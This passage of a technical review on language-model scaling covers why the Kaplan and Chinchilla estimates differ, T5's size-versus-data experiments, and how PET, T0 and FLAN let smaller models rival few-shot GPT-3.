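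Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the fix Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The last correction addressed batches of half a million tokens, which left small models only a few hundred training steps. It used no decay and still reproduced DeepMind's result. Decay does lower the loss, especially at larger scales, but it hardly changes the best split between parameters and data.

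Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar explanation mostly by calculation. They started from DeepMind's loss formula, excluded embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

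Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count inflates the exponent a = β/(α + β) because it exaggerates the size differences between small models. By Pearce and Song's conversion, models with 1 million and 100 million non-embedding parameters have about 5.7 million and 122 million in total, so the counted size grows 100-fold while the true size grows only 21-fold. The loss therefore seems to fall more slowly with size, which lowers the estimate of α and so raises a. The effect fades in large models, but most of Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models as a check and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

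The two accounts differ on how much each error contributed. Pearce and Song attribute the adjusted figure of 0.73 almost entirely to the counting, and didn't look at warm-up. Porian and colleagues get 0.72 when they fix the tuning but leave both the counting and the warm-up as Kaplan had them. Both groups agree that counting matters most and that learning-rate decay matters little. All of these errors shrink as models grow, so OpenAI went wrong largely by extending trends from small models to large ones, where the errors matter less.

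### How firm is 20 tokens per parameter?

DeepMind's study was also internally inconsistent. The formula fitted by its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.51 and the ratio fell to about 20, in line with the other two methods. The original fit had stopped early, which also explained its implausibly narrow error range of 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs.

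For training budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the data are consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, the optimal model could have as many as 2 trillion parameters (at 4 tokens per parameter) or as few as 650 billion (at 40).

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differ from those implied by the models' stated dimensions by up to 15.2%. Refitting with three different ways of counting left the best tokens-per-parameter ratio near 20 each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was more harmful, because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.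 Subtracting 40 million from every model lowered α to about 0.2, which would raise a to roughly 0.65. Leaving out embeddings is a similar distortion, so this result supports the explanation of Kaplan's error. The refits are weaker support for the ratio of 20, since they all used the same DeepMind runs.

The most recent challenge is to the second method, which has become the most popular of the three. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss curve at a fixed budget is not really a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true minimum even when the data contain no noise. For DeepMind's published exponents, the resulting error in tokens is at most about 5%. The error is larger when the model sizes tested at a given budget aren't centred on the best one.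 If this offset changes from one budget to the next, the estimated exponent is also wrong.

Czech and colleagues applied this to the runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million. The waste is modest for such a large error in the token count because loss changes little near its minimum. After they filtered out off-centre points and budgets whose losses showed no clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

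Their yardstick assumes that the additive law is correct, a weakness they acknowledge. The Skaling law of Videau and colleagues fits several sets of runs better, but its outer power k doesn't affect which split is best, so a = β/(α + β) still holds. For the seven pairs of α and β in the previous section's last table, that formula gives values of a from 0.42 to 0.55, all far below 0.73.

The evidence for growing parameters and data at nearly equal rates is therefore strong, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Researchers get different exponents even from DeepMind's own runs, depending on which runs they select and how they fit them. Czech and colleagues get about 0.57 from a subset of the runs, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51. Data quality may also affect the ratio. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that better text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter, although Porian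 and colleagues suspect that repeated text caused part of that result. Small differences in the exponent have large effects over long extrapolations. A budget of 10²⁶ operations is about 33,000 times DeepMind's largest experimental budget, and extrapolating that far with an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the recommended model size almost threefold.

### What "compute-optimal" leaves out

The compute-optimal split ignores everything a developer pays for except training compute.

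The most obvious omission from the compute-optimal calculation is the compute needed to run the model. Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher, a side benefit of its better split between parameters and data, but a developer can go further by training an even smaller model on more data. By the refitted law, a model half of Chinchilla's size needs about 29% more training compute to reach the same loss, but then uses half as much compute on every token it processes. This offsets the extra training compute after about 2.4 trillion tokens of use, which a popular product would soon pass. Czech and colleagues observe that developers of small and medium-sized models now usually train well past the compute-optimal point on purpose, while the largest models are often trained close to it.

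A developer with plenty of chips and a deadline might prefer a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the most compute-efficient size reaches the same loss in 45% fewer training steps but uses 20% more compute.

The rule also assumes that enough text is available. DeepMind's runs all used less than one pass through their data, so every token was new. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. A developer who can't find that much good text has to repeat some of it or build a model larger than the compute-optimal size, and the fitted exponents don't cover either case.

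Finally, the split is optimal only for pretraining loss. Porian and colleagues list this as a limitation of this whole line of research, including their own work. Most few-shot abilities do not appear in models as small as theirs, and they warn that fine-tuning can disrupt the regular patterns seen in pretraining.

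## What did T5 show about size and data in fine-tuned models?

The T5 study by Raffel and colleagues was an early controlled test of how model size and training data affect scores after fine-tuning. Using four times the compute to train a larger model raised the SuperGLUE score about twice as much as using it to train the baseline model for longer, partly because the baseline had already been trained on a lot of text for its size.

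### The baseline model

Raffel and colleagues started with a standard baseline model and changed one thing at a time. The baseline was an encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack and about 220 million parameters. They pretrained it on C4, about 750 gigabytes of English web text from which they had removed menus, code, offensive words and duplicate passages. They hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the model to predict them. Pretraining ran for 524,288 steps and covered 34 billion tokens, counting both hidden and visible ones. This was only a fraction of C4, so no text was repeated.

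Fine-tuning took another 262,144 steps. Raffel and colleagues merged the SuperGLUE training sets into one and did the same for GLUE, the older and easier collection. They saved a copy of the model every 5,000 steps and, for each task, reported the score of the copy that did best on the development questions. This slightly inflates the scores of every variant, because they used the same questions to choose the copy and to score it.

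The baseline averaged 71.4 on SuperGLUE and 83.3 on GLUE over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.24 points. Without pretraining, it scored 53.0 and 66.2. Raffel and colleagues ran the other variants once each and assumed that their scores vary as much between runs as the baseline's. If so, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on SuperGLUE and 0.3 on GLUE.

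### Four ways to spend four times the compute

Raffel and colleagues tested several ways to use four times the compute. They trained the same model for longer, used larger batches, trained a larger model, increased both model size and training time, and trained several models and combined their predictions in an *ensemble*.

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
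|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 220 million | 34 billion | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| 4× the steps | 220 million | 137 billion | 85.3 | 74.7 |
| 4× the batch size | 220 million | 137 billion | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| 2× the size, 2× the steps | 440 million | 69 billion | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| 4× the size | 880 million | 34 billion | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of four models | 4 × 220 million | 34 billion each | 84.8 | 71.7 |

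Quadrupling the training added 3.4 points on SuperGLUE, while quadrupling the size added 6.7, a gap of more than five standard deviations. The gap was less clear on GLUE, at 0.6 points (under two standard deviations), and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, at 1.4 points (nearly three). Doubling both size and steps did about as well as quadrupling the size. It scored 0.9 points lower on SuperGLUE and 0.3 higher on GLUE, and either difference could be chance. The ensemble helped on GLUE but barely changed the SuperGLUE score.

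The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of size and data. The runs with more steps also had proportionally more fine-tuning, and the larger models had 16 or 32 layers per stack instead of 12, so they differed in shape as well as size.

The starting point matters more, because the baseline already had about 156 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal figure of about 20. Choosing by loss would therefore also have led to a larger model. Under the refitted additive law, quadrupling the baseline's size lowers the loss by 0.23, and quadrupling its tokens lowers it by 0.12, the same two-to-one ratio as in the SuperGLUE gains. The close agreement is partly luck, because the law comes from decoder-only models that predict the next token, and SuperGLUE scores need not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. Still, the T5 result can be explained without assuming that fine-tuning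 favours size.

### Repeated text and better text

C4 is so large that even the longer runs never repeated any text. To test the effect of scarce data, Raffel and colleagues trained the baseline on a smaller part of C4, repeating it many times to reach the usual 34 billion tokens.

| Unique tokens | Passes | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 34 billion | Under 1 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 72.0 |
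| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 59.3 |

Sixty-four passes over the data did no clear harm, as one score fell slightly and the other rose. At 256 passes both scores fell by more than chance would explain, and beyond that they dropped steeply. The training loss kept falling as the data set shrank, which suggests that the model was memorising the text. Even so, pretraining on 8 million tokens repeated 4,096 times gave a better result than no pretraining.

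T5 may tolerate repeated data unusually well because its training hides tokens at random, so the same text can produce a different training example on each pass. Raffel and colleagues suspected that larger models would overfit more, but they tested only one model size.

The choice of training text mattered about as much as the amount. Training on an uncleaned version of C4 lowered the SuperGLUE score by 3.3 points, nearly as much as four times the training raised it. Using a 20-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia and books instead of C4 raised the score by 1.9 points. Almost all of that gain came from MultiRC, a reading task that draws heavily on fiction. The share of MultiRC questions that the model answered completely correctly rose from 26% to 51%.

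### The ladder from 60 million to 11 billion parameters

Raffel and colleagues trained the final T5 models in five sizes and increased pretraining about thirtyfold, to roughly 1 trillion tokens. They also improved the training method by hiding longer stretches of text, mixing labelled tasks into pretraining and fine-tuning on each SuperGLUE task separately. The scores below come from the official test questions.

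| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | GLUE | SuperGLUE | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1 trillion | 17,000 | 77.4 | 63.3 | 46.0 |
| 220 million | 1 trillion | 4,800 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| 770 million | 1 trillion | 1,400 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 1 trillion | 370 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| 11 billion | 1 trillion | 95 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 94.8 |

Each model has roughly four times as many parameters as the one above it, but each increase in size adds less to the SuperGLUE score than the one before. The gains are 12.9, 6.1, 4.1 and 2.5 points. The largest model came within a point of the estimated human score of 89.8. On COPA, which tests cause-and-effect reasoning, the smallest model did no better than guessing.

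The comparison across T5 model sizes measures the effect of size with the number of training tokens held roughly fixed. It doesn't measure how much data can replace size, because no small model got extra tokens. Training compute also grew about 180-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The data mix differed slightly too, because Raffel and colleagues gave larger models a higher proportion of unlabelled text, expecting these models to overfit the labelled tasks.

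A further experiment trained the original 220-million-parameter baseline, with its original recipe, on 1 trillion tokens, thirty times as much text as before. Its development score on SuperGLUE rose 2.5 points, from 71.4 to 73.9. The improved recipe, at the same size and with the same number of tokens, added another 1.7 points, for a score of 75.6. The run with only 137 billion tokens had reached 74.7, perhaps helped by its longer fine-tuning. For a model this small, most of the benefit of extra text seems to have come by that point.

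The model with 880 million parameters scored 78.0 after 34 billion tokens. The smaller baseline scored 4 points lower, despite using 30 times as much text and nearly 8 times the training compute. This is again consistent with the additive law, which predicts that a model of the baseline's size would need about 74 times as much text to match the larger model's loss.

### A rough exchange between size and data

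In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained the same five T5 sizes for 524,288 steps, the short training length Raffel and colleagues used in their early experiments. Comparing the two sets of models shows roughly how extra training text affects each size.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE, short pretraining (Tay and colleagues) | SuperGLUE, 1 trillion tokens (Raffel and colleagues) | Difference |
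|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 62.9 | 63.3 | 0.4 |
| 220 million | 69.8 | 76.2 | 6.4 |
| 770 million | 76.0 | 82.3 | 6.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 78.0 | 86.4 | 8.4 |
| 11 billion | 79.2 | 88.9 | 9.7 |

The differences between the two series of models overstate the effect of data, because the second series also had a better training recipe and separate fine-tuning for each task. In the controlled experiment at 220 million parameters, the extra text accounted for only 2.5 points. But the difference between the series tends to grow with model size, which fits Videau and colleagues' finding that extra data lowers the loss more in larger models.

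In one case in the table, more data did make up for smaller size. The model with 770 million parameters and 1 trillion training tokens scored 82.3, compared with 79.2 for the model with 11 billion parameters and short pretraining. Some of that lead must come from the recipe, so it is safer to treat the two as roughly level. The smaller model has about a fifteenth of the parameters and used about twice the training compute. The larger model was easy to match because it was trained on only about 3 tokens per parameter. Like GPT-3, it had too little training data for its size.

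### Shape matters as well as size

T5's largest models differ from the smaller ones in shape as well as size. Above 770 million parameters, Raffel and colleagues kept 24 layers in each stack and widened the parts inside each layer, because Google's chips are most efficient at large matrix multiplications. The shrinking gains at the largest sizes might therefore reflect an awkward shape as well as diminishing returns to size.

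Tay and colleagues tested this with more than 200 designs, from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. They found that adding layers usually improved fine-tuned scores more than adding width. A model with 1.1 billion parameters and 36 layers per stack scored 79.3 on SuperGLUE, level with the standard 11-billion-parameter model's 79.2, and needed about a seventh of the arithmetic. The larger model had a clearly lower pretraining loss, 1.43 against 1.56, but this did not give it a higher SuperGLUE score after fine-tuning.

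In another pair, a very wide model with 12 layers per stack had a lower pretraining loss than a narrower one with 32 layers, but it scored lower on SuperGLUE (76.5 compared with 79.9).

Tay and colleagues still find that larger models do better over a wide enough range of sizes. Their warning about pretraining loss applies to choosing between models of similar size, where the one with the lower loss can do worse after fine-tuning. The benefit of adding layers fades at around 32 to 36, and deep models run more slowly when spread over many chips because each layer has to wait for the one before.

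### Do the results carry over to decoder-only models?

Most developers have since moved from T5's encoder-decoder design to decoder-only models, though these scored lower in Raffel and colleagues' experiments. A decoder-only model with half the parameters of the encoder-decoder baseline and about the same compute per example scored 56.5 on SuperGLUE after next-token pretraining, 15 points below the baseline. Letting every input token attend to all the others raised the score to 64.9, and also switching to hidden-token pretraining raised it to 68.1. Little of the gap came from the number of parameters, since an encoder-decoder whose two stacks shared one set of parameters, which halved the total, scored 70.7.

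Those models were all about the same size. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the designs at five sizes, from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. They pretrained every model on about 1.6 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on more than 1,800 instruction-following tasks. The table gives average few-shot scores on a separate set of common tests.

| Parameters | Encoder-decoder, before fine-tuning | Decoder-only, before fine-tuning | Encoder-decoder, after | Decoder-only, after |
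|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.5 | 26.2 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 billion | 27.8 | 32.8 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| 2 billion | 30.9 | 35.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 38.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion | 35.1 | 43.4 | 61.3 | 59.0 |

Prediction error fell at similar rates in encoder-decoder and decoder-only models as they grew. At equal size, the decoder-only models predicted text better but needed about twice the training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that decoder-only models were best at nearly all compute budgets except the smallest. One likely reason is that a decoder-only model learns from predicting every token, whereas these encoder-decoders predicted only the second half of each passage.

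Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder and 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model had about the same loss when predicting text, but the decoder-only model led by 3.7 points in few-shot tests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder led by 4.1 points.

Google has also converted existing decoder-only models. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, copied the parameters of Gemma 2 models into both an encoder and a decoder and trained the result on up to 2 trillion more tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on seven SuperGLUE tasks, so their average scores aren't comparable to T5's. The original models scored 75.5 with 2 billion parameters and 82.5 with 9 billion. The converted version of the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder, scored 88.1, so changing the design raised the score more than a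 fourfold increase in size did. Much of this gain probably comes from letting each input token draw on the tokens both before and after it. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports 85.9 and 90.8 for Gemma 2 models converted into encoders alone.

To check whether extra pretraining explained the gain from conversion, *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* trained the original 2-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens. Its average on a broad set of pretraining benchmarks rose only from 47.9 to 48.6, while conversion raised it to 49.7. The original 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.7. Across model sizes, these benchmark averages predicted fine-tuned SuperGLUE scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but among models of the same size the average correlation was 0.05, which supports Tay and colleagues' warning.

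The benefit of conversion may shrink as models grow. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with the newer Gemma 3 models. After instruction training, the converted models outscored the originals on science and coding tests by 22 points at 270 million parameters per stack, 17 at 1 billion and 2 at 4 billion. The originals had different and heavier instruction training, so the comparison is loose. Before instruction training, the largest converted model did worse than the original on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 53.1 compared with 65.7.

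## What did GPT-3 show about few-shot prompting, and did smaller models match it?

T5 learned most tasks from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, OpenAI tested whether a large enough model could do a task given only a few dozen examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. It could on many tasks, and larger versions did better. Within a year and a half, other researchers matched many of its scores with much smaller models by training them on tasks, not simply by pretraining them on more text.

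### Eight sizes, one amount of text

Brown and colleagues trained each of the eight versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. They tested every version zero-shot, one-shot (with a single solved example) and few-shot. The table gives scores for TriviaQA with 64 examples in the prompt, two-digit addition with 50, and the SuperGLUE development questions with zero, one and 32 examples per task.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, few-shot | Addition, few-shot | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | SuperGLUE, one-shot | SuperGLUE, few-shot |
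|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

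The TriviaQA score rose smoothly, by 6 to 14 points with each increase in size. Addition stayed below 12% up to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumped to 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. Memorised answers probably don't explain the jump, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from a similar test and found only 17. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring. The 13-billion-parameter model's addition score also depended on the number of examples in the prompt, falling from 73% with one example to 55.5% with 50.

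Larger models also often gained more from examples. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, including solved fill-in-the-blank passages in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but cut the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%. The largest model didn't always gain the most, though. On TriviaQA, going from no examples to 64 added 3 points for the smallest model, 16 for the one with 13 billion parameters and 7 for the largest.

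Some of the benefit of examples comes from showing the model what an answer should look like. With no examples, all eight models scored zero on WiC, the SuperGLUE task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Random guessing would score about 50%. The zeros lower every model's zero-shot SuperGLUE score and make the first example look more valuable than it was.

The GPT-3 series can't show that few-shot prompting needs a large model, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Tokens per parameter fell from 2,400 in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest, while training compute rose about 1,400-fold. No small model was trained on enough extra text to match the largest model's compute. Under the refitted additive law, the five smallest models could not have matched the largest model's loss with any amount of text, but the 13-billion-parameter model could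 have done so with about 19 times as much. Chinchilla later scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TriviaQA with 64 examples in the prompt, using fewer than half the parameters but nearly five times the text and almost twice the training compute.

### GPT-3 against a fine-tuned T5

On the official SuperGLUE test, few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8. The largest T5, with a sixteenth of the parameters, had already scored 88.9 after fine-tuning. The two models differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

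| | T5-11B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 billion | 175 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | About 1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | About 3.3 × 10²² | About 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Labelled examples per SuperGLUE task | 250 to about 101,000 | 32 |
| Use of those examples | Fine-tuning | Prompt only |
| Pretraining task | Fill in missing stretches of text, plus some labelled tasks | Predict the next token |
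| Architecture | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
| Pretraining text | Cleaned web pages | Filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia |

The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. The labelled examples probably account for much of it, and the architecture may matter too. GPT-3 did worst on tasks that compare two pieces of text, and even with 32 examples it scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than guessing. T5's encoder processes both texts together, which may make such comparisons easier. GPT-3 came closer to T5 on COPA, scoring 92.0 against 94.8.

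On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with 64, compared with 50.1% for the fine-tuned T5-11B. A version of T5 with extra pretraining aimed at question answering reached 60.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with more parameters can hold more facts, which would explain why T5 scored lower despite being trained on more text. But GPT-3's training also included more than three passes through Wikipedia, and T5 did better on Natural Questions, another factual test, scoring 34.5% to GPT-3's 29.9%.

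### Fine-tuning a small model on 32 examples

A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of labelled examples. Schick and Schütze (2020) did this in *It's Not Just Size That Matters* with ALBERT, a Google model with 223 million parameters. ALBERT is a *masked* language model, which means it learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Schick and Schütze trained it with *pattern-exploiting training* (PET), which works in four steps.

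1. *Rewrite the task.* A researcher turns each question into a sentence with a blank and chooses a word for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the model might see the passage, the question and then "Answer: ___", with "yes" and "no" as the candidate words. Because wording can matter a great deal, the researcher writes several of these *patterns*.
2. *Fine-tune several models.* For each pattern, three copies of ALBERT train on the 32 labelled examples. Training raises the score that the model gives the right word in the blank relative to the wrong ones.
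3. *Label more text.* The tuned models together label up to 20,000 further examples that have no labels. Each pattern's vote counts in proportion to how accurate it was on the 32 examples before any training. The resulting labels are probabilities, such as 80% "yes", rather than firm answers.
4. *Train one final model.* A fresh copy of ALBERT learns from these labels and replaces the whole group.

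A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations. Each model trains on examples that a random subset of the other models labelled most confidently, and the training set grows with each generation.

PET originally worked only if every answer was a single token. Schick and Schütze extended it to longer answers by giving the model several blanks to fill. It first fills the blank it is most confident about, then uses that token as context for the other blanks.

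The table compares the methods on the official test questions and adds the fully fine-tuned T5. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for MultiRC, whose score falls when a method misses right answers or accepts wrong ones.

| SuperGLUE task | GPT-3, 32 examples | ALBERT with PET | ALBERT with iPET | T5-11B, full training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
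| CB (whether a statement follows from a text) | 75.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its sense) | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 75.4 | 76.6 | 74.1 | 88.1 |
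| ReCoRD (a name missing from a summary) | 90.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 93.4 |
| Overall score | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

ALBERT has about 1/800 as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored slightly higher overall. Its biggest leads were on CB and WSC, while GPT-3 was clearly better on ReCoRD. Neither model learned WiC from 32 examples. Both scored far below T5, which was trained on the full training sets.

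ALBERT takes more computation to run than its parameter count suggests. *ALBERT* (2019) introduced two techniques for cutting the number of parameters, one of which reuses the same parameters in every layer. The model therefore does far more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters (223 million).

### How fair was the comparison?

PET used thousands of unlabelled examples that GPT-3 never saw, taken from SuperGLUE's own training sets with the labels removed. Schick and Schütze addressed this by skipping the last two steps and using the group of tuned models directly. On three tasks (CB, RTE and MultiRC), the group averaged 68.0 on the development questions, compared with 66.6 for the final model and 65.4 for GPT-3. So PET can do well without unlabelled text, which it needs only to produce a single small model. Without that model, BoolQ would need 18 copies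 of ALBERT, totalling 4 billion parameters, still only about a fortieth of GPT-3's size. iPET does depend on unlabelled text, because each generation learns from it.

The choice of patterns is a stronger objection to the comparison. When Schick and Schütze gave PET only OpenAI's wording for GPT-3, its average on the same three tasks fell to 63.1, below GPT-3's. Combining OpenAI's patterns with their own raised it to 68.3. They argue that this is a strength of PET, because a researcher with 32 examples can't tell which wording is best, and PET can make up for a bad one by combining several. However, someone still has to write good patterns for PET to use.

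GPT-3 may have had similar help. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings for WiC and used development questions to choose the number of examples for some other tasks. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested prompts chosen using only the few labelled examples that few-shot learning allows. These did barely better than randomly picked prompts and much worse than prompts chosen with many held-out examples. The paper concludes that earlier work may have greatly overestimated few-shot ability.

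PET's lead over GPT-3 is also small enough to depend on which training examples are drawn, so it is safer to describe the two as about equal than to call PET better. With three different random sets of 32 examples, the group of tuned models averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 across the three tasks, and the second of these scores is below GPT-3's.

The choice of base model made an even bigger difference. Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT because it was the best masked model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full data, which someone with only 32 examples would not know. In a test with slightly different patterns, PET averaged 71.8 with ALBERT, 63.7 with RoBERTa (another masked model, with 355 million parameters) and 52.0 with GPT-2 (a decoder-only model with 345 million). The GPT-3 version of about the same size as GPT-2 averages 44.0 on the same tasks with prompting alone. Fine-tuning on 32 examples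 therefore seems to help a decoder-only model too, but leaves it far below the largest GPT-3.

PET produces a separate model for each task, whereas GPT-3 handles all eight with the same parameters and needs only a new prompt. PET also mostly chooses among given answers, so it can't replace GPT-3 for writing an article or continuing a story. Schick and Schütze left both multitask training and open-ended generation to future work. They reported that PET takes only several hours on a single graphics processor, so a separate model for each task may be acceptable to someone with only a few tasks.

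### Training on many tasks to prepare for new ones

Multitask fine-tuning avoids training a new model for each task. Developers fine-tune a model once on a large collection of tasks, each phrased as a plain-English request, and then give it new kinds of task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. T5 had originally been trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which is poor preparation for answering prompts, so it was first trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. T0's developers then fine-tuned it on 39 labelled data sets, with an average of eight prompts for each. Volunteers wrote the prompts in any wording that a fluent English speaker would understand.

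T0's developers kept four kinds of task out of training, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and working out what a pronoun refers to. They also left out every data set that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on nine of 11 data sets from the four excluded kinds of task, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The developers compared T0's median score across all their prompts with OpenAI's published GPT-3 score from a single prompt.

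That choice probably favoured GPT-3. OpenAI had reported 63.5% on RTE with no examples. T0's developers ran GPT-3 themselves with ten different prompts. It scored 58.8% with OpenAI's wording and a median of 53% with the other nine, which is close to guessing. T0 may therefore have scored higher partly because it handles unfamiliar wording better, which is useful but not quite the same as being better at the task.

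T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, where the model completes a story or sentence. Next-token training already prepares GPT-3 for these tasks, and instructions add little. Removing the instructions raised T0's HellaSwag score from 34% to 58%, still well below GPT-3's 79%.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google tried the same idea on a much larger model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they fine-tuned a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters on about 60 data sets and called the result FLAN. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets, and on ten it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also fine-tuned four smaller models. Fine-tuning improved performance on new tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that a small model uses up its capacity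 learning the training tasks and has none left for following instructions in general.

T0 is evidence against such a general rule, since multitask training improved it at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. Its developers offer two possible reasons for the difference: T5 was first pretrained to predict hidden tokens and has an encoder, and their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. They didn't test the first reason, but they found that more prompts per data set usually raised scores on new tasks. Any minimum size for benefiting from multitask training may therefore depend on the model family and training recipe.

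Google later applied the approach to T5 on a larger scale. According to *Transformer models* (2023), the Flan-T5 models range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and were trained on 1,836 tasks, some with worked reasoning steps. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that a smaller model trained on an expanded version of this data outperformed OPT-IML-Max, which has 175 billion parameters, on two collections of tests kept out of training. OPT-IML-Max had also trained on many tasks, so a lack of such training doesn't explain its lower scores. Better training tasks can apparently make up for a large difference in size, at least on these tests.

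### What made up for the missing parameters?

T0 had more pretraining text than GPT-3 and a multitask stage, so either could explain its success. Its developers also tested the same T5 model without the multitask stage. That model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as GPT-3, but it didn't beat GPT-3 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. T0 beat GPT-3 on every data set for that task. The extra text was not enough by itself, although a model trained only to predict the next token might have done better with the same amount of text.

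The evidence for PET is more direct. ALBERT averaged 43.0 on CB, RTE and MultiRC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples, without patterns, and 66.6 with PET. Schick and Schütze also compared PET with few-shot prompting on a single model, XLNet, which can take longer inputs than ALBERT. XLNet got 56.3% of CB questions right with 32 examples in the prompt and 88.7% with PET. Pretraining and size were the same, so the gain must come from how the model used the examples.

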